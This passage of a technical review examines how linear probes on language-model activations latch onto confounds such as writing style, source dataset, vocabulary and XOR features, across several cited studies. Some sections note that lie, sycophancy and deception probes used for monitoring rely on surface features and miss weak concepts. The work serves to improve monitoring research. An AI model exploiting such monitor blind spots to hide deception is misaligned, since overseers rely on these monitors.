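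- **Random negatives:** the Gemma model under study answers instructions from all three genres, without being told about any concept. All 500 concepts share these negatives.
- **Hard negatives, in the test set only:** GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, picks an unrelated meaning of one of them, and writes an answer that uses the word in that sense. For mathematical roots, this could be a text about the roots of a tree.

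Averaged over two layers in each model, the linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.940 and the difference-of-means probes 0.942, which was not a significant difference. A classifier that used only word counts, and no activations, reached 0.914.

The training texts contain several proxies for the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so writing style correlates with the label. Genre does too. Only 15% of the negatives answer coding instructions, so a probe for a programming concept can classify most negatives correctly by detecting code. The linear probe also trains on individual tokens, and every token in a positive text is labelled positive, even those unrelated to the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the word-counting classifier exploits statistical biases in the generated text, and a linear probe could do the same.

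The hard negatives remove some of these proxies at test time. GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, and they contain words associated with the concept, so a probe that relies on GPT-4o-mini's style or on single words should wrongly flag them. But they are not close neighbours in the sense used above, because the benchmark's prompts exclude any alternative meaning that overlaps with the concept at all. For side effects, a text about a tablet computer could qualify as a hard negative, but one about the dosage of a tablet could not.

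There are also few of them. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, who used the benchmark's smaller ten-concept version, count 36 positives, 36 random negatives and 2 to 8 hard negatives per concept. The full benchmark has about 76 test texts per concept, which suggests around four hard negatives each if the other numbers are the same. AUROC on a mixed test set is the average of the AUROCs against each kind of negative, weighted by how many there are. A probe that separated random negatives perfectly and only guessed on the hard ones would therefore score

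(36 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.95

The published averages are slightly below this. They are too coarse to show whether the probes succeed on hard negatives, because errors on random negatives could also lower the score.

The benchmark also tests whether adding a probe's direction to the activations makes the model write about the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the difference-of-means directions scored 0.239, and adding the linear probes' directions scored 0.098. The difference-of-means directions scored higher than the linear probes' even though the two methods detected concepts equally well. Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern with their truth probes.

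### Texts with a concept present and then absent

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, May 2026) matched its positive and negative examples more closely. It built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, copying the sentence structure but changing the meaning.

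The researchers then relabelled every text with a classifier, also built by prompting GPT-4o, and kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. Its labels matched 92 to 98% of the human labels, depending on the concept. The researchers also removed pairs containing words that named the concept, such as "ambitious" or "aspire". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

The study covers three model families, with seven models in all. The table gives the probes' test accuracy at layer 15 in one model from each family, using the activation at the last token:

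| Model | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89% | 89% | 95% | 90% |

The shared template largely rules out sentence structure as a proxy, although the researchers checked this only by reading samples. The same model also wrote both texts, so a probe cannot use the model's style to predict the label, the way it could in AxBench.

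But the pairs differ in more than the concept. In one ambition pair, the positive example is about a startup founder who pioneers technology, and the negative is about an elderly gallery visitor who has curated artefacts for a museum. A probe could tell them apart by their vocabulary. A probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy on the average of Llama's layer-0 activations. These represent each token before the model has used any context, so word choice alone was enough for most of the accuracy.

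The instructions to GPT-4o left other proxies for the label. The positives for ambition had to show it in a positive way, so a cheerful tone may correlate with the label. The negatives had to be irrelevant to the concept and could not even show its opposite. This discouraged the neighbours that would test the probe hardest, such as contentment for ambition, or admiration and ordinary resentment for envy. A few appeared anyway, including a text in which someone admires a profile picture, but accuracy on the whole test set is little evidence of how well the probe classifies them.

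Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on random labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the original probes rely on a meaningful link between activations and labels rather than a superficial one. The control does make memorisation unlikely, but random labels break the link with every correlate as well as with the concept, so a probe that relied entirely on tone or vocabulary would also fall to about 50%.

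A better test of whether the probes detect only topic used 50 stories for each concept. Each story had 32 sentences, and the concept appeared in only two of them. On average, the ambition probe's output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 in the rest, so the probe cannot have been detecting only the story's general subject. But GPT-4o was again instructed to make the concept obvious in the two sentences and to keep the others irrelevant to it. The stories therefore don't show how the probe treats sentences that come close to the concept without expressing it.

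### From easy negatives to hard ones

The most direct way to test whether a probe relies on an easy difference is to score it on both kinds of negative. Balasubramanian and Feizi did this for three methods on the ten AxBench concepts. Their own method, HARP, gives a language model a searchable database of 26 million activations and the texts they came from. The model uses the database to build difference-of-means probes, and it can write its own negatives that resemble the positives but lack the concept.

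HARP had an AUROC of 0.892 on all negatives and 0.856 on the hard negatives alone. An activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, fell much further, from 0.877 to 0.756. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features without using labels, scored lower on both sets, at 0.704 and 0.693. HARP's small drop might come from the negatives it can generate for itself, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The test set has only about 48 hard negatives in total, so the smaller differences may be noise.

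These hard negatives share words with the positives but differ in meaning. The drop was larger for Schwarz's probes, which were tested on harmful and harmless requests matched on topic and form.

As the side-effect example suggests, a probe trained on close negatives may still do poorly on other close negatives. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports results for probes trained on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and similarly worded harmless ones. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, a separate set that also includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these harmless OR-Bench prompts. The two sets also have different harmful prompts, so the new negatives may not account for the whole drop.

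The same experiment compared the probes with classifiers that were given only the text. The best of these scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, and for one model the confidence intervals overlapped. Part of what the probes learned from XSTest was apparently specific to that dataset.

Probes can clearly outperform text classifiers even when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, on three scales. On 220 queries with deceptive surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three scales right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text-based classifiers. The activations evidently carried information that those classifiers could not extract from the text.

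The choice of negatives can also change a conclusion about the model. Earlier work found that probes trained on English prompts detect harmful requests almost as well in other languages, and concluded that the model's representation of harmfulness carries over to those languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with two sets of negatives. The easy negatives were ordinary instructions from a different dataset than the harmful prompts. Prompt length alone separated these from the harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.688. The hard negatives came from XSTest, where length gave an AUROC of only 0.534.

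With easy negatives, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives, it was 0.997 in English and 0.990 in Spanish, but fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Balani and Panda trained a separate probe for each set of negatives, so the lower scores do not show that a probe trained on easy negatives fails on hard ones. They conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in languages with little training data.

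Another possible explanation is that the English probe for the hard set relied partly on correlates that translation into Swahili or Amharic destroys. Its high scores in Spanish and French are evidence that it didn't rely only on English words, but it could still have used a correlate that survives translation between well-resourced languages. Training a new probe on Amharic prompts with hard negatives would help to decide between the two explanations. If the new probe scored well on held-out pairs, the activations would contain a usable difference that the English probe had missed.

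## Which of two correlated features a probe follows

When a concept and a correlate both classify the training data perfectly, the labels don't determine which one a probe learns. In the worked example, the probe followed the topic because we assumed that the network encodes the topic four times as strongly as the concept. Researchers tested this idea on real activations in an experiment published in August 2026. They trained classifiers on many pairs of completely confounded features and checked which feature of each pair the classifier had learned.

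### Contests between 37 features

Two of the features are the language of a text and whether it contains code. The researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on the two missing combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, label X | test |
| **English** | test | training, label Y |

Suppose a classifier is trained to label Spanish code X and English prose Y. Both the language and the presence of code predict the label, so testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which feature it uses. If it labels the Spanish prose X and the English code Y, it is classifying by language, and if it does the opposite, it is detecting code. A language model fine-tuned on this task classified by language.

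They did the same for 37 features. Some concern style or structure, such as hedging, a formal tone or the use of questions. Others concern content, such as false claims, harmful advice, medical subjects and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). The rest are artificial marks, such as a planted word, a random string or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. They could build all four combinations of the two features for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. For each of these pairs, they trained probes on both possible correlations, for example Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which gives 1,326 contests.

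Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the two features separately. Passages in both classes came from the same pool of topics, so topic could not predict the label. For the medical feature, the researchers paired subjects such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. They matched passage lengths in the test set but not in the training set.

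The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and three kinds of classifier:

- **Mean-pooled probe:** a linear probe on the average activation over all tokens of the passage. The model sees only the passage.
- **Decision-token probe:** a linear probe on a single activation. The model reads the passage and a question asking whether it belongs to category X or Y, and the probe uses the last token before the answer.
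- **Fine-tuned model:** the researchers update all the model's weights so that it answers the same question correctly.

The probe results below are for the mean-pooled probe unless stated otherwise.

### Strength as a rating

To score a contest between features f and g, the researchers took the classifier's log-odds in favour of f on each of the two test combinations and averaged them. The unit is the nat, and a margin of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. They then gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength* s, chosen by least squares so that

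margin(f, g) ≈ s(f) − s(g)

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language had a strength of 9, code 4 and lying −3. Language should then beat code by 5 nats and lying by 12, and code should beat lying by 7. Adding the same constant to every strength would not change these predictions.

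The 37 ratings might have failed to summarise the results for all 663 pairs. For example, probes might have followed code over hedging, hedging over formality, and formality over code. To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted them on the other pairs and predicted the missing result.

| | Mean-pooled probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the left-out pair predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
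| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation of strengths with four other models | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |

Of the four other models, one is 19 times as large and two are from different families, but this comparison used only 100 of the pairs. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout predicted it 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Word counts predicted it about 67% of the time, but some features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, necessarily change which words appear.

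### Why the larger feature wins

A feature's strength for the probe was close to how far the feature moved the average activation. The researchers measured this shift as a difference of means, balancing the other feature in the pair so that its effect cancelled out.

The arithmetic of the worked example explains the result. Let f and g now stand for half of these differences, as vectors. A difference-of-means probe trained on the confounded pair then points along f + g. Measured from the midpoint between the two training averages, a passage with f but not g has an average score of

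(f + g)·(f − g) = ‖f‖² − ‖g‖²

The two f·g terms cancel, so the formula holds even if the directions overlap. The margin is therefore one number for f minus one number for g, which is why a single rating per feature works. The researchers' probes were logistic regressions with a strong penalty on the weights, which point in approximately the same direction.

The formula also gives the same margin if the pairing in the training data is reversed. In the experiment, reversing the pairing changed which feature was learned almost only for fine-tuned models. One of these learned mood when it had to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy.

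Holstege and colleagues showed that the penalty itself also favours large features, because a direction with 16 times the variance incurs a sixteenth of the penalty for the same contribution to the score. Scaling each entry of the activation to unit variance, as some probing studies do, doesn't remove this advantage, because the entries remain correlated. On the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 23.6 percentage points lower with this scaling than with whitening, which puts it about ten points below the accuracy with no preprocessing.

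However, the spurious feature is not always the larger one. This may be why whitening did not help on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, even though it made the probe rely on directions with less variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the supposed shortcut, may not be a large feature in MultiNLI and may even be needed for the task.

### Lying and sycophancy near the bottom

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole passage, so they change the activations of nearly every token. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. If one of these weak features is confounded with language or tone in the training data, a probe will therefore probably learn the language or tone.

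Choosing a different layer doesn't solve this. Language was strong in the early layers and especially the late ones, but much weaker in the middle, where argumentative structure ranked near the top. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer. Harmfulness varied more between layers, and was more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model, though mainly for fine-tuning.

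The researchers rewrote passages to make the losing feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence a dramatic lie, but this also had little effect on the probes. It shifted them by 0.22 nats on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 nats in clear contests, and changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. Fine-tuned models shifted by about 3.7 nats. One classifier had learned to separate emotional lies from neutral truths. When given a passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic drive the tides, it still grouped the passage with the neutral texts.

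"Lying" here means that a passage contains at least one clearly false claim. The model reads the passage but did not write it, whereas lie detectors trained for monitoring usually use activations recorded while a model produces its own answer. The low rank may not hold for those detectors.

The study also tried naming the intended feature in an instruction, such as to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models shifted towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and at 27 billion parameters they did so even when the named feature was lying. Mean-pooled probes barely shifted, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed every token in it. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on its activations on the passage, which are all that a probe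 can use.

Training data that separates the two features did help. For both probes and fine-tuning, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. This differs from the least-squares example, where the share determined the result, and is closer to the maximum-margin case, where a few counterexamples can be enough.

The researchers also added one of the two missing combinations in full to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards that feature, and the probes classified the remaining combination correctly 69% of the time. They failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly for lying and similar features. When the competing feature was leetspeak, the extra combination had little effect.

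Confounding is less of a problem when the two features are only partly correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified concepts about equally well when the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data was 0.5 or lower, and less well when it was higher. In an easy task, the correlation is usually well above 0.5.

The August study calls for caution because language models wrote and checked nearly all the data. The researchers only spot-checked this pipeline, and they name it as their biggest concern. A human designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, and they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The result for probes is more credible than that, because the calculation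 above predicts it. But the contests involve only two features at a time. When the researchers confounded six features, probes and fine-tuning agreed less, in a way that depended on the layer.

### An earlier result on networks in training

A similar preference appears when researchers train a whole network rather than a probe. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images they had made of coloured, textured shapes. A linear classifier on the upper layers of the untrained networks could already identify colour best, then shape, then texture.

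In a follow-up experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. The trained network's activations mainly represented colour when the features were colour and shape, and shape when they were shape and texture. The feature it mainly represented was always the one that had been easier to read before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network.

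A network can favor the easier of two features even when that feature is less reliable. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 bits. A weighted sum could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits, but the hard one required computing the XOR of two properties of the other 16, which is true when exactly one of the properties is true. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network favored the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time.

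Hermann and Lampinen ranked features by how accurately a linear classifier could read them, whereas the August study ranked them by size. The two rankings can differ, since a small feature with little noise is easy to read, but a penalised probe would rely on a larger one instead. A probe also cannot suppress features in the frozen network, so any feature it doesn't use remains in the activations.

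### The puzzle of XOR features

Every correlate so far is one a researcher could in principle notice in the texts. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses a less visible kind, which Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, described in 2024.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth (a) on statements that are never about geography (b). Since b is always false in this data, "a XOR b" has the same value as a for every statement. If the network represents this XOR along its own direction, nothing in the training data separates it from truth. On statements about geography, b is true, so the XOR is the opposite of a. If the network represents truth and the XOR equally strongly, the probe weights them equally, their contributions cancel on these statements, and accuracy falls to 50%.

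The irrelevant feature never varies in the training data, so checking for correlations with the label would not reveal it. If networks represented arbitrary combinations of features this way, and with equal strength, a probe should fail whenever any of those features changed between training and testing. To prevent this, the training data would have to vary every feature the network represents.

Marks thought such XORs were implausible and tested for them in LLaMA-2-13B. He took the true and false statements about cities from Marks and Tegmark, some of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in a statement, although this XOR is of no obvious use to a language model.

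When Marks shuffled the network's weights, the probe no longer beat 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present. High dimension alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. It is unclear how general the result is. Another researcher made a preliminary attempt with a different model and Amazon reviews, and probes for a similar XOR reached only 75%.

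Probes often do transfer, which is puzzling. In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements.

### How size may resolve it

The XOR is also completely confounded with the concept, so the same formula applies. Once b changes, the average score of a true statement is the squared size of the truth feature minus the squared size of the XOR. If the truth feature is twice as large as the XOR, the score falls from 4 + 1 = 5 to 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe loses some of its margin but still gives the right answer.

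With several irrelevant features, the probe's score can fall gradually. Suppose truth has size 4 and its XORs with ten features that are constant in training each have size 1. A true statement scores 16 + 10 = 26 in training, 24 after one of the ten features changes and 6 after all of them change. This fits the common observation that probes get worse as the test data become less similar to the training data. The probe would fail after any single change only if XORs of three, four and more features were also equally strong, because a change in one feature would then reverse exactly half of all the combinations.

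There is some evidence that XORs are smaller. Marks looked at the directions along which the model's activations on his statements varied most. The "not" feature appeared along the first direction and the "Alice" feature along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

One explanation is that a network represents a feature slightly differently when another feature is present, because the same components compute both. A probe can use this small but systematic difference to detect the XOR of the two features, even though the network never computed the XOR for any purpose.

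*Compressed Computation* gives another reason why a probe would follow the basic feature. It describes a small network that learned to compute, for every pair of its inputs, whether both are on. A linear probe can read any logical function of two inputs from the network's activations, including their XOR. But the largest weight needed is 4 for a single input and 13.3 for the XOR, so the usual penalties on weights favour the single input. This is a toy model, and according to the paper, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can favour the XOR in some settings.

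Some XORs may be large because they mean something. Marks found that truth probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements than from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements. When the statements are about which country a city is in, the XOR of "this statement is true" and "this statement contains 'not'" tells whether the city is in that country, which is useful for a language model to represent. In plain statements, this XOR is the same as truth, so a probe trained only on plain statements can follow either.

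### When probes transfer

The published evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests trained on four base models kept working when applied unchanged to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The difference vector between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the training dataset, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Even after a 35-degree rotation, 82% of the vector's length lies along its old direction. However, a correlate in the prompts would still be there for the new model, so a probe that relies on one could transfer just as well.

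Transfer to new kinds of text is harder and depends on the training data. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tested probes that predict how much of a model's answer remains to be written. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat a baseline that always predicts the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 transfers to other datasets. Probes trained on synthetic datasets beat it in 2 of 28, both between the same two counting tasks. This may be because natural text varies in more ways, so fewer irrelevant features stay constant or correlate with the label, but the study doesn't isolate this as the cause.

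*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a clearer failure. Probes for language learners' proficiency performed 37.9% worse outside their training distribution, apparently because they had learned the language and topic of the texts. Even when a probe transfers poorly, the activations may still contain a more general feature. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions a deception probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training dataset, while other directions in the same activations transferred.

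## Probes for types of reasoning that read the source dataset

In the experiments with pairs of competing features, the researchers could test each probe on the two combinations missing from its training data. Studies of types of reasoning usually take each class from a different dataset, which leaves no such combinations to test on.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three types of reasoning. *Deduction* draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if every ball in a bag is white and these balls came from the bag, then these balls are white. *Induction* generalises from cases. If every ball drawn from the bag so far was white, the rest probably are too. *Abduction* infers a possible explanation. If every ball in the bag is white and these balls are white, perhaps they came from the bag. If a language model handles the three types differently,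 its activations might show which one it is using.

### A perfect score on three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a probe's accuracy can support such a claim. They gave Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks:

| Dataset | Label | A typical problem | Options | Model's accuracy |
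|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive | a passage and a question about its logic | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | inductive | a science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | abductive | two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2% |

Each problem's label depends only on its dataset, so every ARC problem counts as inductive. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

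All the prompts follow one template and end with the same words, so the last token's activation starts out identical for every problem. Any information about the rest of the prompt has to reach it through the layers, which could explain the rise with depth even if the model doesn't work out the type of reasoning as it processes the problem. A probe for the number of answer options should show a similar rise.

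A probe for the source dataset also reached 100% at layer 32. This result was certain in advance because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label the same 250 problems, and renaming the classes changes neither the probe's weights nor its accuracy. The equal scores confirm that the two properties are perfectly confounded, but we can't use them to determine which one the probe reads.

Sahoo and colleagues have a better argument that the probe reads the source dataset. They concede that ARC questions may involve a mix of reasoning types, so a probe that detected the reasoning each problem requires should disagree with some of the labels. The probe matched all of them, which is decent evidence that it relies at least partly on the source. This result doesn't show whether the activations also represent types of reasoning.

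### Why regressing out the source settles nothing

In the study's main test, Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove format from the activations. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from the problem's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the residual. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

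However, a linear probe had to fall to about chance here whatever the model represents. With ordinary least squares, the best prediction of an activation from its source alone is the average activation for that source. The residual of problem i is then

rᵢ = xᵢ − μ_source(i)

and the average residual is zero in each source. Since each source is also a reasoning type, the average residual is zero for each type too. Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression doesn't change this.

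*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves that when the average activation is the same in every class, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. When the classes have equal average activations, a linear score also has the same average in every class. With a convex loss, replacing the varying scores in a class by their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant score does at least as well. The converse also holds, so erasing a concept so that no linear probe can detect it requires making the class averages equal.

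Accuracy can still differ slightly from 33.3%, because ridge regression shrinks its predictions slightly, which leaves a trace of the original differences, and because the theorem concerns loss rather than accuracy. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a brain-imaging study, notes that a linear classifier can sometimes separate two conditions with equal averages because their noise differs. Its researchers subtracted the class averages to measure how well a classifier could do without them.

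To see why the test can't distinguish format from reasoning, write the average activation of class k as

μₖ = m + sₖ + rₖ

where m is the overall average, sₖ is the shift due to the source and rₖ is the shift due to the type of reasoning. The regression subtracts all of μₖ, so both shifts disappear, whatever their sizes. If whichever shifts are present are large enough for a perfect probe, the results are the same in three very different cases:

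| What the activations represent | Probe for type | Probe for source | Either probe after the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 100% | 100% | about 33% |
| Type of reasoning only | 100% | 100% | about 33% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | about 33% |

If the regression's columns were named "deductive", "inductive" and "abductive" instead of after the datasets, every number would stay the same, and the same logic could be used to conclude that the separation is entirely due to reasoning.

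Brain-imaging researchers use this kind of regression when the confound only partly overlaps with the target. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. They call the variance related to gender but not to brain size the "true signal", and the variance related to both the "confounded signal". Regression removes the confounded signal, but some true signal can survive because the correlation between gender and brain size is about 0.63. Source and reasoning type are perfectly associated, so by this definition there is no true signal to find.

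Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source dataset may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would not settle the question either. Removing the number of options places the αNLI average midway between the LogiQA and ARC averages but leaves the difference between those two datasets intact, and the study had already found that a probe separates them almost perfectly. Accuracy would therefore probably stay well above chance, and the remaining difference could come from vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning.

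The data don't show whether the model represents types of reasoning or whether format accounts for everything. The datasets look so different that format could easily be enough for a perfect score, and a text classifier would help to test this. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns probes for whether a model has already seen a benchmark, recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone. If such a classifier also scored 100% here, the probe's score would not be evidence of anything beyond those differences.

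### Option count, written reasoning and steering

The only surface classifier in the study uses the number of answer options, and its reported accuracy looks wrong. Two options always mean an αNLI problem, so the classifier should get all 250 of those right. Four options mean LogiQA or ARC, and choosing the same one every time gets another 250 right. Accuracy should therefore be

(250 + 250) / 750 = 66.7%

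Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%, which they describe as the share of αNLI problems. A classifier that gives the same answer to every problem would get that score. Perhaps the code recorded the same number of options for all three datasets. That mistake wouldn't affect the residual test, because the source determines the number of options, but it would understate how much the number of options reveals.

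The researchers also tested the reasoning that the model wrote out. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion for deduction. They then used the model's last-layer activations to compare each written solution with the three descriptions, and assigned it to the most similar one. The assigned type matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three datasets.

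But if the figure covers all 750 solutions, the standard error under guessing is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 750), or 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. According to the paper, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. The solutions also differ in subject and vocabulary, though, which could produce some agreement without any difference in reasoning. A measure this crude could also miss real differences, and the researchers report no test of it on solutions whose type was known.

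The last test was steering. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference between the average activations of two types, scaled it, and added it at layer 32 while the model retried problems it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when the researchers added one of 20 random directions of equal size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so

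p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The comparison with random directions is a sensible control, but the experiment was too small to support a negative conclusion. It used at most 15 problems. With 15, the targeted direction fixed six and the random ones fixed 4.75 on average. With only 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single random direction that fixed as many problems as the targeted one would have made the result non-significant at the 5% level.

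Solving more problems is also an indirect measure of whether a direction controls the type of reasoning, because a model could switch from deduction to abduction and still get the answer wrong. How often the type of reasoning changed is a more relevant measure, but the paper reports only that the targeted and random directions were "comparable" on it. Since the steering direction contains both sₖ and rₖ, a failure to steer can't be used to distinguish format from reasoning either.

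### Comparing probes trained on different datasets

The confound can also enter when researchers train a separate probe for each type and compare the directions. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang and Lei, 2026) used one dataset each for deduction, induction and abduction. Within each dataset, the probe separated successful from failed reasoning, so the source could not predict the label. The three directions were nearly at right angles, and Wang and Lei conclude that language models represent the types of reasoning in largely distinct directions.

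The datasets differ in both format and reasoning, so either could explain why the directions differ. All the successful examples came from a prompt designed to support correct reasoning and all the failed ones from a weaker prompt, so a probe could detect the effects of the prompt, which may vary between datasets. Right angles between the directions are also weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

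Wang and Lei's steering results give some reason to think the directions affect performance. Adding the deduction direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the deduction dataset from 48.95% to 55.22%. But on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, all three directions raised accuracy by similar amounts, from 76.26% to between 77.75% and 78.31%. This could be a general benefit to reasoning rather than an effect of one type of reasoning.

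### A dataset that could decide

Researchers can separate reasoning from source only if each source contains several types of reasoning and each type appears in several sources. Sahoo and colleagues recommend using benchmarks in which all three types share a format, and probing for subtypes within one dataset.

Even when all the questions come from one benchmark, a probe could predict the type of reasoning from the kind of puzzle. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) labels each question as deductive, inductive or abductive, but its deduction examples include mathematics and physics problems, its induction examples are figure series and analogies, and its abduction examples include Sudoku and chess.

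*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. It uses 216 deductive and 216 abductive problems built from the same 27 sets of terms, including the white balls and the bag. According to its lists of patterns, both tasks use the same eight pairs of premises, and only the correct answer changes. Nothing follows deductively from "everything in the bag is white" and "these balls are white", but a good explanation is that the balls were in the bag. The model is still asked for a conclusion in one task and the most plausible hypothesis in the other, so researchers would have to vary the wording until no phrase identifies the task.

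Induction would also need matched problems. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) describes a program that generates inductive and abductive questions about fictional worlds. The published questions combine the two types, but a similar program could generate each type separately, using the same names and sentence patterns for both.

Suppose researchers had all three types in three sources: syllogisms, short stories and science questions. Regressing out the source would then be informative. If source and type shift the activations independently and each source contains equal numbers of each type, the average for source j is m + sⱼ + r̄, where r̄ is the average of the three reasoning shifts. Subtracting it from the average for type k in that source leaves

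(m + sⱼ + rₖ) − (m + sⱼ + r̄) = rₖ − r̄

This regression removes the source shift and keeps the differences between types. Researchers should fit it on the training data alone, because Snoek and colleagues found that fitting it on the whole dataset can push accuracy below chance.

A stronger test is to train the probe on two of the sources and test it on the third. Fomin (2026) used this method in *When Benchmarks Lie* to test probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was excluded from training. The test is impossible on Sahoo and colleagues' data, because without LogiQA there would be no deductive problems to train on.

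If the reasoning probe classified examples from the held-out source accurately, it would have to be using a feature that correlates with the type of reasoning across sources. If it failed, the model might still represent the types along different directions in each source, which separate probes trained within each source could detect.

The labels would also have to match the type of reasoning the model uses. In half of the problems in Abe and colleagues' abduction task, one hypothesis follows deductively from the premises, but the correct answer is that neither is a good explanation. GPT-4 got all of these problems wrong when its prompt had no worked examples. It may have been drawing the deductive conclusion. If so, a probe that correctly detected deduction would be marked wrong, because the problems are labelled abductive.

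## Probes for evaluation awareness that read the prompt's format

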